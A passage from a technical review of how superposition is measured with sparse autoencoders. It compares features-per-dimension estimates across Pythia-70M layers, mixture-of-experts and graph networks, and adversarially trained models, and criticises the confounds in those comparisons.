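Another control trains the SAE as usual, but on a randomised network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs scored similarly on these metrics whether the transformer was trained or random. This agrees with an earlier test in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights and still found latents for single tokens.

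The correct count for a random transformer need not be zero, however. Its first layer might assign each of 50,000 tokens a random direction in 768 dimensions. Each token is then a sparse feature whose direction overlaps with others, and a suitable readout can identify which token is present. The layer therefore holds about 65 features per dimension in superposition without any training. An estimator that counts the input properties a layer carries should return a high value here, while one that counts only learned features should return zero, which requires comparing the trained network with a random one.

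Gaussian noise is a better test of whether an estimator detects superposition where there is none. If a layer's m coordinates are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, no set of directions is special and m numbers describe the activations completely, so a measure of superposition should return at most 1. But ψ could be 2, because an SAE needs two latents per axis, one for each direction. Running the same procedure on Gaussian vectors with the covariance of the real activations would show how much of a measured ψ comes from the SAE alone.

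## Comparing layers, widths and architectures

Most published uses of these measures are comparisons, which need only a correct ranking. But the ranking can depend on which measure we use, the list of features, the number we divide by, and how well an SAE fits each layer.

### The layers of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues applied their entropy-based count F to Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. In each layer they measured the output of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the output of the MLP, which processes each position separately. They also measured the residual stream, the running total to which both outputs are added. All three have 512 dimensions. The features were the latents of SAEs that Marks and colleagues had already trained. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. The inputs were 20,000 text samples from the Pile, a public text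 collection.

MLP outputs had the highest counts, followed by the residual stream and then attention. The counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. The highest count was at MLP 1, in the second layer, but Bereska and colleagues give two different values for it.

| Count for MLP 1 | Number | Divided by 512 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 32,768 | 64 |
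| Latents that fired | 21,000 | 41 |
| F, in the caption of the plot | 10,000 | 19.5 |
| F, in the text | 5,600 | 10.9 |

The paper describes the peak as 20 times the number of neurons, which fits the value of 10,000, and doesn't explain the value of 5,600. Both values put ψ far above 1, but they differ by a factor of 1.8, about as much as the largest effect of dropout that the same team measured with F. If 5,600 is correct, MLP 1 may not be the peak.

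The MLP's neurons are the 2,048 units in its hidden layer, not the 512 numbers in its output. Dividing the feature count by 2,048 gives 4.9 or 2.7 features per neuron.

The three places have the same width, dictionary size and input text, so these cannot explain the ranking, but the SAEs might. If attention outputs are smaller than MLP outputs, the same L1 penalty would lower the count more for attention outputs. Bereska and colleagues don't report the reconstruction error or L0 for each place. They repeated the measurement with three random seeds, but the seeds only reshuffled the text, so the results don't show how much F would vary between SAEs.

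### The same settings can fit layers differently

Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings. SAEs for other models show how much can still differ.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, choosing from those with about 16,000 latents the one whose L0 was closest to 100. On the paper's test prompts, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. A lower feature count at layer 22 could therefore mean that the layer has fewer features or that the SAE missed more of them.

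*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports "massive superposition" in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Its sparse autoencoders had 4,608 latents for layers of width 1,152, with 32 active at a time. Between 0 and 70 latents were dead in each layer, leaving 3.94 to 4 live latents per dimension. This count can't be used to compare the layers, because the researchers set the ratio of latents to dimensions at 4 before training. Explained variance fell from 85% in the early layers to 77% in the last. The paper takes this to mean that later layers have more distributed representations, but the drop could also occur because later layers need more than 32 active latents.

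The choice of L0 can change how two layers compare. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists SAEs with 196,608 latents for the MLPs of Pythia-2.8B. The last column is calculated from the share of live latents.

| Layer | L0 | Share of latents that are live | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0 | 95.6% | 188,000 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 74.8% | 147,000 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 42.9% | 84,000 |
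| 16 | 29.0 | 99.8% | 196,000 |
| 16 | 54.9 | 99.9% | 196,000 |

Layer 16 has 4% more live latents than layer 4 when we compare the sparsest SAE for each layer, and 2.3 times as many when we compare the densest.

Comparing SAEs of similar quality doesn't fully solve this. We can measure quality by replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions remains. For layer 4, the SAE with an L0 of 20 preserves 86% of that contribution and the one with an L0 of 43 preserves 87%, but the first has 28% more live latents.

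### Fixing K or fixing K/m

To compare layers of different widths, we can give every SAE either the same number of latents, K, or the same expansion factor, K/m. Suppose layer A has 500 dimensions and 3,000 features, layer B has 2,000 dimensions and 16,000 features, and an SAE learns one latent per feature until it runs out of latents or features.

| Dictionary size | Latents per dimension, layer A | Latents per dimension, layer B |
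|---|---|---|
| K = 8,000 for both | 6 | 4 |
| K = 4m | 4 | 4 |
| K = 16m | 6 | 8 |

The true values are 6 and 8. With K fixed at 8,000, the SAE for B runs out of latents, so the ranking is wrong. With K = 4m, both SAEs run out, so the layers tie. Only K = 16m gives the correct ranking, because both SAEs then have enough latents.

A large dictionary causes a different problem if the SAE splits features. In the extreme case where every latent fires, setting K = 16m gives 16 latents per dimension for both layers, which is just the expansion factor. Setting K = 8,000 gives 16 for A and 4 for B, but this difference comes only from the layers' widths. Neither result is evidence about the layers' features.

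Most of Bereska and colleagues' SAEs, including those for their image classifiers, have K = 4m, so ψ cannot exceed 4. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M have K = 64m, which raises the limit to 64. The ψ of 11 or 20 for MLP 1 in Pythia-70M therefore could not have occurred in the image classifiers, whatever features those networks had.

### Mixture-of-experts networks

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses k of them for each input. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared such layers with ordinary dense layers using toy models. Each expert compresses the planted features with its own matrix W^e and reconstructs them, and the output is a weighted sum of the active experts' reconstructions. Their measure is

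(1/k) Σ_e p_e ||W^e||_F² / m,

where m is the width of one expert and p_e measures how much the router uses expert e. It is a Frobenius count for each expert, averaged over experts and divided by the width of a single expert.

The main comparison has 100 equally important features. The dense model has 20 dimensions, and the others divide the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with 1, 2 or 5 active at a time. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts grew.

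Part of this trend may come from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that expert e is used and as its average weight in the output. The formula divides by k to get an average, which works for the probabilities because they add up to k. If p_e is instead the weight, the values already add up to 1, and dividing by k makes the score k times smaller. This would lower the scores of the models with 10 and 20 experts by factors of 2 and 5, so twenty experts that each stored one feature per dimension would score 0.2 instead of 1. These reductions match the order of the reported results.

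The extra division would be correct for a feature that only one of five active experts stores. If that expert has a weight of 1/5, it has to return five times the feature's value, which requires a squared column norm of 5. But if all five store the feature with norm 1, the division undercounts it. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model, because k is 1.

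Even then, the ranking depends on which dimensions we count. In a smaller example with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of them, and a model with three experts of width two represented 8. Dividing by the total width of six gives 1.67 for the dense model and 1.33 for the expert model. But only one expert is active on each input, so the expert model represents that input with two numbers and the identity of the active expert. Dividing by the two active dimensions instead gives the expert model a score of 4, which ranks it above the dense model.

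Total width is a sensible denominator for measuring how a network uses a fixed number of parameters, and active width for measuring how much it represents for a given amount of computation. The dense model also had a lower reconstruction error at every sparsity, so the networks being compared do not perform the task equally well. Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results carry over to large language models.

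*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts and dense language models from the OLMo family by training probes to detect labelled concepts from the activations of a few neurons. Probes that used one neuron often worked almost perfectly in the experts but poorly in the dense models. The paper concludes that sparse routing reduces superposition, but the test measures how well concepts align with neurons. Rotating the activations can change this alignment without making the concepts' directions overlap. The test also doesn't count features or dimensions, so we cannot convert its result into features per dimension.

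### Graph networks

A graph network takes a set of connected nodes, repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours, and then pools the nodes into one vector for the whole graph. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, measured superposition in three types: GCN, which averages over neighbours, GIN, which adds them up and applies a small network, and GAT, which weights them by attention. Their superposition index is

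SI = (number of active features) / (effective rank of the matrix of feature directions).

For nodes, a feature's direction is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to detect a chosen concept. For whole graphs, it is either such a weight vector or the average activation vector of a class. The denominator of the index is the number of dimensions these directions effectively span, so unused dimensions don't affect the index. For the pentagon, the index is 5/2, even in a layer of width three.

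In the first experiment, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes of up to 16 types, and the network had to detect which types occurred on adjacent nodes. Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer, using 16 random seeds per setting. As the layer got wider, the index fell, rose around a width of 16, then fell again. In wide networks, the average squared overlap between class averages came close to the Welch bound, while the overlap between node features was often as high as between random directions, or higher.

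The numerator changes with width, because a concept counts as active only if the network has learned to detect it. Pertl and colleagues found that the rise near 16 typically came where the number of active features stopped growing. They suggest that as networks widen, they use the extra dimensions first to spread out existing features, then to add new ones, and then to spread those out.

For class averages, the index also has a minimum that depends on the number of active features. Pertl and colleagues subtract the mean of the class averages before computing the effective rank, which removes one dimension. Even orthogonal classes therefore score 16/15 = 1.07 if there are 16, 1.33 if there are four and 2 if there are two. If narrow networks learn fewer classes, this alone would make the index fall as width grows. Centring cannot explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears with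 the node probes, which are not centred.

In the second experiment, the networks had to detect combinations of cycles, such as a triangle and a hexagon in the same graph. The layers had 16 dimensions and only four kinds of cycle to represent, but the index was often above 1. The table shows how often at least two of the four probe directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9, across 250 training runs per network type.

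| Network | Pooling | Nodes | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |

The order GCN, GAT, GIN is the same at the node level and the whole-graph level, with both mean and maximum pooling. Switching from mean to maximum pooling reduced near-duplicate directions at the node level in all three architectures, but increased them at the whole-graph level in GAT and GIN.

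These near-duplicates might not be features in superposition. A probe passes if its AUC is at least 0.6. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A layer that stores only a rough signal for "this node is in a short cycle" could pass the tests for both triangles and squares. The two probes would then point the same way and count as two features, although the layer stores one number and cannot distinguish triangles from squares. Requiring accurate recovery of each concept separately would rule this out.

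### Adversarial training

Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models became more vulnerable to them as features per dimension increased. They briefly tried adversarial training to reduce superposition, but did not pursue it because it was complex and resource-intensive. Later studies disagree about its effect on superposition.

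| Study | Networks | Measure | Feature list | Divided by | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy models | Frobenius count | Planted | Width | Falls |
| Elimadi | Toy models, sparsity 0.78 to 0.90 | Frobenius count | Planted | Width | Falls |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet18 on ImageNet | SAE reconstruction error | None counted | Nothing | Falls |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | F | SAE latents | F without adversarial training | Rises or falls |
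| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | F | SAE latents | F without adversarial training | Falls in early layers, rises in late ones |

In Bereska and colleagues' small networks, whether F rose or fell depended on the task and the width. F rose to as much as twice its original value when the network had to distinguish only two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks add features that help them resist attacks if they have spare capacity, and drop features otherwise.

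They also varied the width of ResNet-18 from a quarter of the standard width to double. For each width they measured how fast F changes, relative to its original value, as the attack size ε grows. This slope was close to zero at a quarter width and nearly 80 at double. A slope of 80 would mean about 3.5 times as many features at an ε of 8/255, a common attack size for CIFAR-10. The trend is based on four widths.

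The slope for each network is an average over layers, weighted by parameter count. In a standard ResNet-18, the last two of the four stages contain about 94% of the parameters and the first contains about 1%. The average therefore mostly reflects the late layers, where F rose by up to a factor of four, and gives little weight to the early layers, where F fell by up to half. An unweighted average would give a smaller increase.

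F can also rise without a layer going into superposition. If F doubles from 0.3m to 0.6m, for example, it stays below one feature per dimension. With K = 4m, F cannot exceed 4m, so a layer whose count rose fourfold must have started with F at or below m. By Bereska and colleagues' criterion, that layer was not in superposition before adversarial training. Reporting ψ alongside the ratios would show which increases raise F above m.

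Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments rather than between the measures. The toy models must reconstruct 100 features using 20 dimensions, so they have little spare capacity. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues' proposal would therefore predict the reductions in the toy models and on ImageNet. This is weak support for the proposal, because nobody measured spare capacity independently, and it is easy to decide which networks had spare capacity once we know the result.

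The two ResNet studies also use measures that can move in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active latents and found lower reconstruction error in more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. Bereska and colleagues interpret a higher F as more superposition. Larger activations alone can both lower the error and raise F. Suppose a layer has 100 features, active one at a time and equally often, ten with strength 1 and 90 with strength 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers each latent's activation by 0.05, so the latents for the weak features stay at zero and F is 10. If training doubles all the activations without changing the features or their directions, the weak features reach 0.08 and their latents become active. F rises to about 19, while the SAE's error falls from 1.7% of the squared activation to 0.6%.

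Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training their SAEs, which removes differences in overall size. Bereska and colleagues mention no such step, so their increases could partly come from larger activations. But if robust training concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions, an SAE can still reconstruct standardised activations better with the same number of active latents, even if neither network has any features in superposition. Computing F, reconstruction error and effective rank on the same networks would help separate these explanations.

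(The layer widths that Gorton and Lewis report, 256 to 2,048, are those of larger networks such as ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64 to 512. This doesn't affect their comparison, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to calculate features per dimension.)

### What a fair comparison holds constant

**Data.** Both networks should receive the same inputs. In the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's ResNet, clean images activated 126 latents on average and strongly attacked images activated 351, so comparing one network on clean images with another on attacked ones would mix the effect of the attack with the difference between the networks. Layers can also produce different numbers of activation vectors. For example, a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10 produces 1,024 per image in its first stage and 16 in its last. Each layer should therefore contribute the same number of vectors, and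 enough of them that the count has stopped rising.

**Activation site.** An MLP's hidden layer and its output have different widths, and a ReLU may act on only one of them. Comparing the hidden layer of one network with the output of another changes both the numerator and the denominator.

Activations from the two networks should have the same average squared length before SAE training, so that a given sparsity penalty has a similar effect on both. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by one factor is enough. Standardising each neuron separately would also change the angles between features.

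We usually cannot match SAEs on both reconstruction error and L0, as the Gemma SAEs illustrate. One solution is to train SAEs at several sparsity penalties and plot the feature count against each measure. If network A has the higher count at equal error and at equal L0, the result doesn't depend on which one we match. If the order reverses between the two plots, the comparison is inconclusive.

**Dictionary size.** When layers have the same width m, fixing the dictionary size K also fixes the expansion factor K/m. When widths differ, researchers should report comparisons at fixed K and at fixed K/m, and test several sizes. If a ranking holds at only one expansion factor, the dictionary may be too small for one layer or large enough to split features in the other.

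SAEs trained with different seeds differ more on some layers than on others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with five seeds on layers of several models, all with an L0 near 64. The average share of features that two SAEs had in common ranged from 6% to 71%. When feature counts differ between networks, training several SAEs on each network shows how much of the difference comes from SAE training, and repeating the training of each network shows whether the difference comes from the architecture or from one particular run.

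### Shared dictionaries

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations from two or more networks or layers using one shared set of latents. For networks A and B, it computes one vector of latent activations z from both networks' activation vectors, then reconstructs A's vector as D_A z and B's as D_B z. Each latent therefore has one activation but two directions, given by its columns in D_A and D_B. If its column is long in D_A and close to zero in D_B, the latent represents something that only network A appears to store.

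Bereska and colleagues suggest training crosscoders on networks with and without adversarial training. Where adversarial training raises F, the crosscoders could show whether the robust network has added variants of existing features or replaced old features with new ones. This is hard to determine with two separate SAEs, because their latents would differ even if the networks were identical.

To compute F for each network, we would need to multiply each latent's activation by the length of its column in D_A or D_B, because z is the same for both networks. This gives two counts from one dictionary, so K, the input data and the seed are the same for both.

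The usual penalty on a latent is its activation multiplied by the total length of its columns, so it can remove a weak contribution entirely. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a feature adds a vector of length 1 to network A and 0.04 to network B. The optimal column for B has length zero, so the feature looks exclusive to A although both networks store it. Differences in activation size can therefore still affect the comparison, as can differences in how well the crosscoder reconstructs each network. The crosscoder can also split one feature into several latents, which inflates both counts.

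A crosscoder also needs matching inputs. This is easy for two versions of one image classifier, but language models with different tokenisers divide the same text into different pieces, so researchers must decide which positions correspond. For layers of one network, a crosscoder's shared dictionary can also count a feature once even if it appears in several layers. The residual stream carries many features from one layer to the next, so adding up separate counts for each layer would include the same feature several times.

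### Which comparisons are defensible

Toy models allow the most reliable comparisons, because both networks have the same planted features and we can inspect their weights. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained toy models represent fewer features than ordinary ones. A model with four experts has a lower Frobenius count per dimension than a dense model with the same total width, when we divide by either total width or the width of each expert. We can't infer from either result how large the difference would be in a trained language model.

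The best comparison between trained networks is between two versions of the same architecture, such as two checkpoints or networks trained by two methods, measured at the same place on the same inputs. Their widths are equal, so we need only compare the counts. If the activations have the same scale and the same version has the higher count across penalties, dictionary sizes and seeds, we can reasonably conclude that it spreads its activity over more latents. The ResNet-18 results could meet this standard with additional checks on scale and reconstruction error.

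Comparisons between layers of one model are weaker, even at equal width, because an SAE may fit some layers much better than others. The order of MLP, residual stream and attention in Pythia-70M is a reasonable hypothesis, but it would be more convincing if it held after matching reconstruction error. The position of the peak remains uncertain until the two values for MLP 1 are reconciled.

Comparisons between models of different widths depend on the rule for choosing K. Measuring overlaps between token vectors doesn't require an SAE, but the overlaps Liu and colleagues measured stay close to 1/m, where m is the model's width, so comparing them mostly ranks models by width.

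Comparing published values across architectures is not yet justified, because Pythia's ψ of 11 or 20, the graph networks' index and the mixture-of-experts score have different numerators and denominators. Even a single measure would need a common rule for which dimensions to count. In Chaudhari and colleagues' smaller example, the experts rank below the dense model when total width is used and above it when active width is used.
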